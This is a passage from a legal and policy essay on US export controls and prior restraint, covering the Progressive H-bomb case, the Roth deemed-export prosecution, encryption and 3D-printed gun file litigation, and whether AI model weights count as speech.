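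The court heard the sensitive evidence behind closed doors to limit the damage. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but Morland and the editors declined clearances because they would have had to promise secrecy. Their own lawyers therefore could not tell them what happened in the closed hearings. The June opinion was also secret, and the defendants could not read it, according to the entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* in MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia. That secrecy is understandable, because Warren's opinion lists the three ideas and identifies the one he thought had never appeared in print.

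The injunction also covered comments on other people's work. In a June talk archived by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR 1979), Knoll complained that he could not confirm or deny anything others had published. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but it made it hard for the magazine to explain the case to the public.

None of this stopped people outside the case from investigating, and the publicity gave them a reason to. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to public libraries and ran articles on what he found. The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the government's own disclosures. His committee passed their letter to the Energy Department, which classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied the government and printed the letter in June.

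Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a hydrogen bomb design contest as a hobby. Contestants worked from public information, and the first to have a design classified by the Energy Department would win. In August Hansen described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. He had not seen Morland's article, and his design was not as good, but the department classified the letter and obtained a temporary order barring the *Daily Californian* from publishing it. On September 16 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter. The government then abandoned its case against *The Progressive*, saying that Hansen's letter had revealed the secret.

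*The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. A month later Morland printed corrections that drew on Hansen's letter and one of the reports from the Los Alamos library. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into the leaks but announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

### What the case settled

A federal trial judge granted a preliminary injunction and later refused to lift it. He decided that publication would probably violate the Act. To his knowledge, the injunction was the first such order against a publication in American history. The case never reached a final judgment, and other courts do not have to follow his ruling.

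Three appeals judges heard the case in Chicago in mid-September. By then the government was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, a claim that would have reached far beyond nuclear weapons. The judges never ruled on that claim. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, disposes of the case with the single word "dismissed". Warren's opinion, which MTSU describes as a continuing precedent, may persuade other judges but does not bind them. No appeals court decided whether the government can treat a private person's deductions from public sources as Restricted Data, or whether the Act covers publication. Later disputes over encryption software raised the broader question of whether computer code is speech.

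Neither side was eager for a final ruling. Before the injunction, Goodale advised the press not to push the case that far, because he feared conservative courts would use the unsympathetic facts to weaken the First Amendment. DeVolpi and colleagues think the Hansen letter gave the government a convenient way to drop the case with its reading of the Act intact. The government can still threaten the next writer with a lawsuit, and the writer can't be sure of winning.

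All four physicists had given evidence for the magazine or in support of its case, so they were not neutral. They concluded that there is no good national security reason to apply the Act to information that people deduce from public sources. But they did not want to abolish classification, and they accepted that secrecy can slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists urged the magazine to consider that the article could harm both nonproliferation efforts and press freedom, and recommended settling out of court. It also warned that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, and also raise political questions that the public needed to discuss.

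Support for restriction continued after the case. In the Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, a speaker at a conference on the case argued that the problem had become keeping bomb information from getting out, and pointed to Libya's purchase of a workable design. But Libya bought that design from smugglers, whom an injunction against a magazine would not have stopped. *The First Amendment and the End of the World* (Harris, 2007) proposed restricting only the most dangerous information, with a warrant before the government seizes anything and a quick court review afterward. It also called for an international agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Quick review might have spared *The Progressive* much of its six-month wait, but it would not have stopped Hansen, who wrote his letter without seeing the article. The government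 would also still have had to tell a judge which passages were dangerous.

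## Military technical data and foreign researchers: the Roth case and deemed exports

Howard Morland's article was published despite the injunction against *The Progressive*. The government has had more success against people who pass unpublished information to particular foreigners. In 2008 a federal jury in Tennessee convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired professor of electrical engineering, of illegally exporting military data, largely because he had let a Chinese graduate student in Knoxville see it. Kidwell, in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, describes this as the first conviction for a deemed export, meaning the release of controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States.

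### What counts as technical data

Roth's research came under ITAR, the State Department's arms regulations. Their definition of technical data in the eCFR includes design and repair information for military items, classified information about those items, software directly related to them, and any information under an invention secrecy order. An inventor who receives a secrecy order on a patent application therefore holds ITAR technical data, even if he has never worked for the military.

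The definition excludes basic marketing material, general descriptions of a system, public information, and textbook science. This boundary is hard to draw because a good brochure explains why a product works. On October 1, 2026, the State Department proposed a clearer test. According to the National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List*, a description would not be controlled if it did not disclose the item's specifications or how the item performs its functions. A company could then say that its drone flies well in gusty weather, but it would need permission to explain to a foreign customer how the drone does this.

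ITAR, like the Commerce Department's rules, treats conversation and inspection as ways of releasing data to a foreigner. Using a password or decryption key to let a foreigner read the data also counts as a release, according to *§ 120.56*, CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the rule on releases.

### Encrypted files

Email and cloud storage made these rules awkward to apply, because a message between two offices in Ohio may pass through a server in another country. Under a State Department rule published in the Federal Register (2019), sending or storing properly encrypted technical data through foreign networks is not an export.

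The eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* lists the conditions. The data must be unclassified and must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as strong as AES-128, a common cipher. The sender may not give any third party the means to decrypt the data, which rules out a cloud company that holds its customers' keys. The recipient must be the sender, an American in the United States, or someone authorized to receive the data. Nobody may send the data from a country under a US arms embargo, or intentionally send it to or store it in one. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the department clarified in July 2025 that data passing through a country on the internet does not count as stored there. The Commerce Department has a similar exception for dual-use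 technology.

This is one of the more sensible adjustments of export law to information. A foreign server may hold a copy of an encrypted file, but the server's owner can't read it, so the rule controls the key instead of the file. The protection lasts only until someone breaks the encryption, and a foreign government could store the file in the hope of doing so later. The exception also doesn't protect a company that sends readable files to the wrong people. Had the rule existed at the time, it might have covered 3D Systems' email backups in Germany if they had been encrypted, but not the designs sent to the firm's Chinese subsidiary, which needed to read them to quote a price.

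### The drone contract in Knoxville

In October 2003 the US Air Force asked for proposals to develop plasma actuators for steering small military drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to influence the flow of air over a wing. The contract went to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority share. Daniel Sherman, one of the company's principals, had been Roth's student. The first phase covered design, and the second covered tests in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft.

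Roth had plenty of notice that the work was sensitive. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Sherman told him which Air Force budget category would pay for the project, and Roth knew that this category implied export controls. He also signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. The contract barred foreigners from the project.

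Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected to Dai, so they divided the work. Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company, and Dai would work at the University of Tennessee without that data. The division broke down, and Dai eventually got the company's weekly reports. He also worked with the Force Stand, a device built to test the actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the device several times.

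When Dai was about to finish his doctorate, Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him. Sherman resisted again, and Roth looked for support from a university administrator, who sent him to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but that its subject was already in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled, and Dai left the project. She also warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on his upcoming trip to China, and Sherman got him to promise that he wouldn't.

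Roth flew to China on May 16, 2006, to lecture at universities. He carried a printed weekly report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a proposal to the Pentagon's research agency. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing, and all but one of its pages carried an export control marking. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. But Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

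The FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint inquiry that same month, according to Kidwell. The court did not record who alerted them. The university is a likely source, since it had just examined the project and warned Roth, and the FBI later thanked it for its "invaluable partnership" in the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Roth himself had brought the problem to the university's attention by asking for approval of a second foreign student. If he had given Nourgostar the reports without asking, Witherspoon might never have heard of the project. In the fall of 2007, after the inquiry had begun, Roth still gave Nourgostar the paper that Dai had emailed.

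In September 2008, after a seven-day trial, the jury found Roth guilty on 17 counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal export, and one of wire fraud for depriving the university of his honest services. Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets to China* gives the total as 18. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Roth began his sentence in 2012, after his appeals failed, and left prison in 2015.

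Because the case was about the release of data, the government did not have to show that China or Iran had gained anything. According to a local reporter cited in *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (Guinnessy, 2009), no witness testified that a foreign government had obtained the data or that Roth had tried to sell it to one. The Air Force later scrapped the project. The judge said that Roth's actions could have harmed national security, which is true of almost any release of unpublished weapons data. Four years is a heavy sentence when nobody showed that any harm had occurred, although Roth had ignored several direct warnings.

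### What the appeals court decided

Roth's first argument was that his data was not yet military. The team planned to test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft before any military one, and he left the project before anyone had put them on an aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in January 2011. The regulations cover information required for the "design" and "development" of military items, so the court held that they apply at every stage of a project whose final aim is a military item. Roth had admitted that all the data was meant for eventual military use.

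This was an easy case because an Air Force contract stated the project's aim. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a laboratory that does basic research on airflow and hopes it will someday have civil or military uses. Federal law forbids judges to review whether the government was right to put a type of item on the Munitions List, so the court could decide only whether Roth's data and equipment fitted the list's descriptions.

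His second argument was about willfulness. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR, punishes only those who violate it willfully. Roth wanted the jury to acquit him unless he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful. It followed a 1998 Supreme Court decision on unlicensed gun dealing and most of the other appeals courts that had considered the question, though one earlier ruling seemed to favor Roth. The Supreme Court requires knowledge of the specific law in a few fields, such as tax, where the rules are so complex that ordinary people can break them innocently. The Sixth Circuit thought arms exports were different because only "educated parties with atypical access" to military technology can make them.

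Roth was certainly such a person. But the Munitions List is highly technical, and a graduate student who joins a project in its third year may have access to controlled data without having seen the contract. The main protection for such people is the rest of the trial judge's instruction, which told jurors that a mistake or a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful is not willful. The prosecution therefore depended on the warnings Roth had received. The same standard gives scientists an unfortunate incentive not to consult export officers, because those who never ask are harder to convict. Civil penalties reduce the problem, because the State Department can impose them without proving willfulness.

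The court also upheld the conviction for exporting the Pentagon proposal, although Roth had never opened the file on his laptop. He knew what the project involved and that the Boeing information was controlled, and the court thought a jury could infer from this that he acted willfully.

### The Commerce Department's rule

The Commerce Department applies the deemed-export idea to dual-use technology, so its rules reach far more workplaces than ITAR does. Under the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, an employer needs a license if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one. Both conversation and hands-on practice can transfer technology. The bureau justifies the rule by arguing that no method of disclosing know-how is more effective than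 working side by side in a laboratory. In June 2026 the government used the deemed-export idea in an order restricting access to two of Anthropic's AI models.

The rule covers tourists, students, diplomats and employees on work visas, but not US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum.

The two departments determine nationality differently. Commerce normally looks only at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian who becomes British counts as British, even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. If his status is unclear, for instance because of possible links to a missile program, the bureau examines his family, professional, financial and employment ties. Under ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency.

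### The fundamental research exclusion

Applied strictly, these rules would make ordinary university science very difficult, since foreign students and researchers work in most American laboratories. The fundamental research exclusion keeps most of that science outside the controls. It goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985 after several years of dispute over Soviet collection of American research. The directive made classification the proper way to protect sensitive government-funded research, and otherwise left fundamental research unrestricted unless a statute provided for controls. Its definition of fundamental research, as quoted by Oklahoma State University, covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but not industrial development, production or proprietary research.

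Both departments adopted the definition, but their versions differ. ITAR limits the exclusion to accredited American universities, while the Commerce rules also allow companies and other institutions to qualify. Research that scientists intend to publish qualifies under the Commerce rules even if no journal ever accepts it. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that under ITAR, unpublished results may not be in the public domain unless a government agency has approved their release. A foreign student might therefore need a license to see a paper's data before publication, even though the student could read the paper freely once it appeared.

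A university can easily lose the exclusion. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, research does not qualify under ITAR if the university accepts other restrictions on publishing it, or if the US government funds it and applies specific controls on access to the results. Roth had published on plasma devices for years and was probably right that much of the underlying science was public, but his project did not qualify because his contract barred foreigners and designated reports as controlled.

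The exclusion also protects only the results of research. The University of Hawaii tells its researchers that information from a sponsor may be restricted to Americans, even when they are free to share what they discover with it. Boeing's data in the Pentagon proposal would have stayed controlled even if Roth had been doing fundamental research.

### Hiring a foreign engineer

Suppose a Michigan company designs infrared cameras for factories and wants to hire a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The company may hire her, since the export rules do not regulate employment, but it has to work out what she will see. It can give her published papers and textbooks. The unpublished design of the camera's sensor, however, is on the Commerce Control List. The company would need a license to send that design to China, so it also needs one to show it to her.

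The question comes up before she arrives, because the visa petition requires the employer to certify whether the job will need an export license, as the New Mexico Consortium, a research organization, notes in its guide *Deemed Export*. The company then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Mondaq's *New Guidance For Foreign Employee Export License Applications* describes what the company must submit. The application includes her passport, visa and work authorization, a résumé covering her education, jobs and any military service, and a letter describing the technology, her duties and the address where she will work. The company also explains how it will use locked rooms, restricted network folders and staff training to keep her from accessing other technology. Until the license arrives, she can work on the camera's housing but not on the sensor.

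Suppose she had moved to Canada as a student and become a Canadian citizen, losing her Chinese citizenship. Commerce would treat her as Canadian, and the company would probably need no license. If the laboratory then won an Army contract to design a weapon sight, ITAR would apply to the new work and would still treat her as Chinese because she was once a Chinese citizen. China is under a US arms embargo, so the company could expect to be refused a license. If she became a US permanent resident, the company could show her both designs without an export license, even though her contacts and skills would not have changed.

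A foreign researcher's past employers matter less than the current one. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an Indian engineer who used to work for an organization on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. An American company can treat him like any other Indian citizen. But if he is only on leave from that organization, the bureau treats whatever he learns as a transfer to his employer, and the company may need a license even for technology it could share freely with other Indian citizens.

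### How well the controls work

The GAO audited the Commerce Department's program in 2002. In fiscal 2001 the department had approved 822 deemed export applications and rejected three. Nearly three quarters of the approved licenses let people from "countries of concern" work with advanced computing, electronics or telecommunications technology. The department attached security conditions to almost all of them, but its staff did not regularly visit employers to check compliance.

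So few refusals might mean that employers apply only when they expect approval, or that the department relies on conditions rather than keeping people out. Still, 822 is a small number for a country that then employed hundreds of thousands of foreign scientists and engineers. Much of their work needed no license, but some employers surely did not know they needed one, and license figures cannot show how many.

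ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* reports that the State Department decided about 25,000 ITAR licenses in fiscal 2026, but that total includes weapons sales and excludes unlicensed releases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the GAO put the programs protecting critical technologies, including export controls, on its list of high-risk government programs in 2007. It complained, among other things, that agencies had no systematic way to evaluate whether the controls were effective. In 2017, it reported some progress in the export control system.

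When the jury convicted Roth, each illegal export carried up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations* (2008). Congress has since doubled the maximum prison term. A professor who knows about Roth will probably call the export office before adding a foreign student to a military project, and this effect on cautious people may be the main benefit of such prosecutions.

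### Nationality as a test

The security argument for deemed export controls is strong in principle. Weapons programs need tacit knowledge, and a foreign engineer who spends three years in a laboratory may take home more knowledge than a spy could get by photographing documents.

But citizenship is a poor predictor of where knowledge will go. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general worried that people from embargoed countries could avoid the controls by becoming citizens of a friendlier country, and recommended using country of birth as well. The department asked for comments in 2005. Universities and companies objected strongly, partly because a scientist who had left Iran as a baby would have counted as Iranian for life. The department dropped the idea in 2006.

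ITAR's rule on past citizenship has a similar effect, and companies abroad have trouble complying with it. According to the law firm WSGR, employers who ask staff about former citizenships risk breaking anti-discrimination or human rights laws in Australia, Canada and the European Union. In February 2022 the State Department proposed to count only current citizenships and permanent residencies, saying that in its experience considering former ones was unnecessary. *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025) still lists the change among the department's planned rules more than three years later. The October 2026 proposal takes a different approach to narrowing the controls, with the department asking which items are now so widely available abroad that they and their technical data no longer give the United States a critical advantage (Mondaq, *Department Of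 State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security responds to the charge of discrimination by saying that it regulates technology, not hiring. This is legally correct but not very convincing in practice. An employer choosing between two good engineers has an obvious reason to prefer the one who needs no license, and the foreign candidate may never learn why she wasn't hired. Some employers also turn away green-card holders and refugees, whom the controls don't cover, and the Justice Department has penalized several for doing so. The harm to research is harder to measure, but Roth's laboratory gives some idea of it. Keeping Dai away from the data meant splitting a small team between two sites, and the arrangement failed anyway.

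Examining each person's ties, as the bureau does in unclear cases, would be fairer and probably more accurate than relying on a passport, but it would be slow, expensive and intrusive to do for every foreign researcher. A citizenship rule is crude, but an employer can apply it by checking a passport. It would probably be better to keep the simple rule, drop past citizenships from it, and limit it to technology that other countries cannot easily get elsewhere. No nationality test would have caught everything in the Roth case, because the person who carried the reports to China was an American.

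## Publishing code and designs: encryption software and printable guns

J. Reece Roth shared controlled data with a few people he knew, so investigators could work out who had received it. A file posted on an open website is available to strangers in every country, and the US government has argued that posting it is therefore an export and needs a license. People who post software and designs have replied that a file is a kind of writing, and that requiring a license to publish it is a prior restraint. The two sides argued over encryption software in the 1990s and have argued over designs for printable guns since 2013.

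### Strong encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the State Department controlled it under ITAR as a military item. The government did this so that the National Security Agency could keep reading the foreign communications it intercepted.

The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s American companies could export software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but usually nothing much stronger. Netscape therefore offered Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption and most foreigners a 40-bit version. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using spare time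 on his institute's computers.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program, in 1991. Friends put it on American computer networks, and copies soon turned up abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors would have had to prove that he had done so willfully, which was difficult because other people had posted the program. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and the investigation had made it better known.

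Zimmermann's supporters had also noticed that the rules did not stop anyone from exporting a book. MIT Press published the PGP source code in 1995, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version from printed pages and put a working copy online, although nobody had exported the software itself.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, tested whether the State Department treated code on paper differently from code on disk. He first asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several ciphers, and the department told him he could export it freely. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. It reasoned that the disk held each program in its own file, which a user could easily turn into working software. Karn sued, and in March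 1996 a federal judge in Washington, Charles Richey, ruled for the government. Richey held that even if the code was speech, the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed. He also held that he could not review the department's decision to put the disk on the Munitions List.

The distinction has some practical basis, because typing out pages of code takes time and a single wrong character can ruin a cipher. But a foreign government or a large criminal gang could easily pay a typist, so the rule mostly inconvenienced people with little money and little reason to hide anything from the National Security Agency.

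### Bernstein, Junger and the retreat of 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use items. Exporters generally found Commerce easier to deal with, but the department refused to give encryption software its usual exemption for published information. A professor could mail a printed program abroad but needed a license to post it on a website that foreigners could reach. Clinton's order justified this by citing the software's functional capacity, the argument on which Karn had just lost.

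Daniel Bernstein had already challenged the State Department's version of the rules. As a graduate student in Berkeley he had written an encryption program, which he wanted to publish and discuss with other mathematicians. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, discussed the decision in 2026 when it faced the same question about gun files. It explains that the Ninth Circuit majority relied on the fact that people read source code, and that cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was ultimately a tool for encrypting messages, even if professors also learned from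 looking at it.

The government persuaded the Ninth Circuit to withdraw the decision and rehear the case. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules before the rehearing, which the court then dropped as moot, so the best-known ruling that code is speech is not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, fared somewhat better. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the court that later upheld Roth's conviction, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court did not strike down the export rules, which Commerce had already relaxed, but sent the case back to the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that a rule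 serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary.

The relaxed rules took effect in January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could sell most encryption products with keys of any length to private customers in nearly every country. Anyone could post freely available source code if they emailed the government its web address.

The courts seem to account for only part of the new policy, which the White House announced in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory. The special treatment of source code was probably a response to his case. But the government also relaxed export controls on object code, the form in which companies sell most of their software, and the Ninth Circuit had expressed no opinion on that. The government had also won in the trial courts against Karn and Junger, so defeat was not certain.

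Foreign competition and lost sales explain more of the change. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and his colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, so foreign buyers who couldn't get strong American software had alternatives. American companies were losing business, online shops and banks needed strong encryption to protect their customers, and a majority of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to loosen the controls. If there had been no comparable foreign products, the controls would have cost American companies less and done more for the intelligence agencies. The lawsuits probably determined how generously the government treated published code, but they are unlikely to be the main reason it gave up controlling strong encryption.

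The Commerce Control List still includes products that use common types of cipher with keys longer than 56 bits. Exporters can ship most ordinary ones under a standing exception, sometimes after a review and sometimes with only an annual report. They still need licenses to sell to embargoed countries, and to sell some products, such as certain network equipment, to foreign governments outside a list of mostly allied states. Encryption designed for military use stays under ITAR. Since 2021, people who post source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

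### The Liberator files

Cody Wilson started Defense Distributed in Texas in 2012. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, he aimed to make the state's power to regulate guns technologically irrelevant. In May 2013 the group posted the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make at home with a 3D printer. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days.

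On May 8 the State Department wrote to Wilson and ordered him to take the files down. It claimed that they were technical data under ITAR and that posting them on the open internet released them to foreigners. Wilson complied, but other websites already had copies, so the order did little to reduce their availability. The department then took about two years to rule on whether the files were subject to its controls.

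Defense Distributed sued in April 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let it publish its files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. As von Sohsten explains, the majority reasoned that if the company won the injunction but later lost the case, nobody could recall the files from the internet, whereas wrongly denying the injunction would only delay publication. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech.

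Judge Warren had reasoned the same way about *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The argument is reasonable for an unreleased file but was much weaker for the Liberator, which had been circulating for more than three years, though the company also wanted to post newer designs. The dissenting judge objected that the government was restraining the publication of lawful, unclassified information merely by invoking national security. She added that ITAR let officials refuse permission almost at will, without meaningful court review.

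The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company distribute its files. A State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds. That may be true, but the government had won at every stage of the case until then. The new administration also planned to move most ordinary firearms from ITAR to the more lenient Commerce rules, so it had less reason than its predecessor to defend the old policy.

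Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued the federal government in Seattle. On July 31, 2018, a few days after Defense Distributed had put its files back online, Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked the part of the settlement that allowed this. In November 2019 he set aside the government's decision. He relied on administrative law rather than the First Amendment, finding that the State Department had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained why files it had recently called dangerous were now harmless.

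The government tried again in January 2020 with formal rules that moved control of most non-military guns, and the files for making them, to the Commerce Department. Another group of states persuaded a second Seattle judge to keep the files under ITAR. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit overruled him 2–1 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision.

This transfer did not fully free the files, because the department limited how its exemption for published information applies to guns. Posting a file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, requires a license if the file is ready to use in a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A design that still needs conversion stays exempt once someone has lawfully published it. The department was trying to separate files that work like machine parts from files that work like blueprints, much as the State Department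 had separated Karn's disk from his book. Here too, the difference in effort is small, because ordinary printing software can often do the conversion.

### The Third Circuit's test

New Jersey had begun its own campaign against the files in July 2018, when its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing them for use by New Jersey residents. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on memory cards. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state except licensed manufacturers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) reprints the Third Circuit's full account of these events.

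Since 2020 the company has published its files online again, but it screens visitors and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States. The threat of prosecution changed the company's official practice, but the company can't control what approved customers do with their copies.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law violated the right to bear arms, was too vague, and restricted speech. After years of dispute over whether a Texas or a New Jersey court should hear the case, a three-judge Third Circuit panel rejected all three claims on February 12, 2026. The gun-rights claim failed because none of the challengers said the law had stopped them from printing a gun. The judges thought the law was clear enough because it covers only certain kinds of digital files, and only those that can program a printer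 to make a gun or its parts.

The company argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. The judges agreed that it can cover code but held that it does not do so automatically. They distinguished coverage, which means that the First Amendment applies, from protection, which means that the speaker wins. Someone who claims coverage has to show that the restricted use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover code with a purely functional purpose.

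The Third Circuit rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music because playing or composing from a score is always expressive, whereas some code only makes a machine do something. Instead, it borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it, but that does not make the robbery speech. The court also cited earlier rulings that treated aeronautical charts as technical tools like compasses, and a book about mushrooms as expression.

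A judge must now consider the code's technical nature (including whether it is source code or object code), how people use it in context, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates. The judge must also consider who is communicating with whom, for example one programmer with another or a person with a machine. The court did not say how much weight each factor carries, so lawyers will have trouble predicting the result for any particular file.

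The complaint failed before the judges had to apply these factors. It listed many kinds of file, including some that New Jersey had not banned, such as text files about gun laws, and did not explain which ones the state law covered, what the design files communicated or how people used them. The court found the assertion that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract" too vague. The trial judge had told the company what was missing and offered it a chance to add the details, but the company declined.

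That decision looks like a gamble on a broad ruling that all code is speech. A detailed complaint might have won coverage for some of the files, but it would also have told the state in detail what each one does. The company did make a serious argument that its files were "mere information stores" that made nothing until a person added software, materials and judgment. Blueprints work in much the same way, and they can certainly communicate ideas.

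Commentators drew different conclusions from the ruling. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the decision, because the judges did not decide whether New Jersey could restrict a file that does express ideas. Everytown supports gun control and had filed a brief on New Jersey's side. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, since it confirmed that code can be speech. That is fair, but a company now has to prove that the code in its own product is speech.

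At least one other judge has applied the Third Circuit's factors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026), California sued CTRLPew, a Florida distributor of gun files, in February 2026, and the company sued back, calling its guides and design files expressive works. Later that month, a federal judge in Florida used the factors in a case brought by CTRLPew and denied the company temporary relief because it had not supplied enough facts.

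### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused on April 10 to rehear the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), docketed on August 12 as No. 26-184, asks the Supreme Court to review the case. The company argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when to consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit first treats source code as speech, then considers its function when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, and if the code is purely functional, the government does not have to justify restricting it.

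The disagreement is real, but the company probably overstates its importance to this case. The Sixth Circuit ruled on source code that a professor wrote for teaching, whereas a design file for a gun part may not be source code. The Third Circuit noted that such files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code.

The petition's first question concerns the long dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and the justices could take the case and resolve only that. The Supreme Court's docket for the petition, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response anyway on September 24, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and at the start of December 2026 the Court had not yet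 announced whether it would hear the case.

### Are model weights speech?

The courts in these cases considered code that people wrote or designs that people drew. Nobody writes model weights by hand, and a person can't read ideas in them the way a programmer can in source code, so in this respect weights are closer to object code. A model's source code, or a paper explaining how the training works, has a much better claim to protection than its weights.

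Model weights would probably fail the Ninth Circuit's test if a judge asked only whether they are meant for human readers. But that court also considered how cryptographers used source code, and AI researchers use weights to study what a model has learned, look for flaws, and check other people's results. A laboratory that releases weights alongside a research paper could argue that they are part of its evidence. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the laboratory would have to persuade a judge to extend a rule about source code to a file that no one can read directly.

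Another precedent, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), may be more useful to the government. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It held that even object code can be speech when one programmer sends it to another, but it upheld a ban on distributing the program because Congress was targeting the program's ability to unlock discs. The government could defend a restriction on a model's weights in the same way if it had evidence that the model gives users a dangerous ability. A rule that also covered many harmless models would be harder to defend.

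The Third Circuit's factors could produce different answers for the same model weights. A university that sends them to another research group to examine has a plausible claim to be communicating, while a company that supplies them to a customer who only wants to run a chatbot is delivering a product. Someone who posts the weights on a public website does both, and the court did not explain how a judge should treat that case. A developer could at least avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by describing exactly what researchers learn from the weights.

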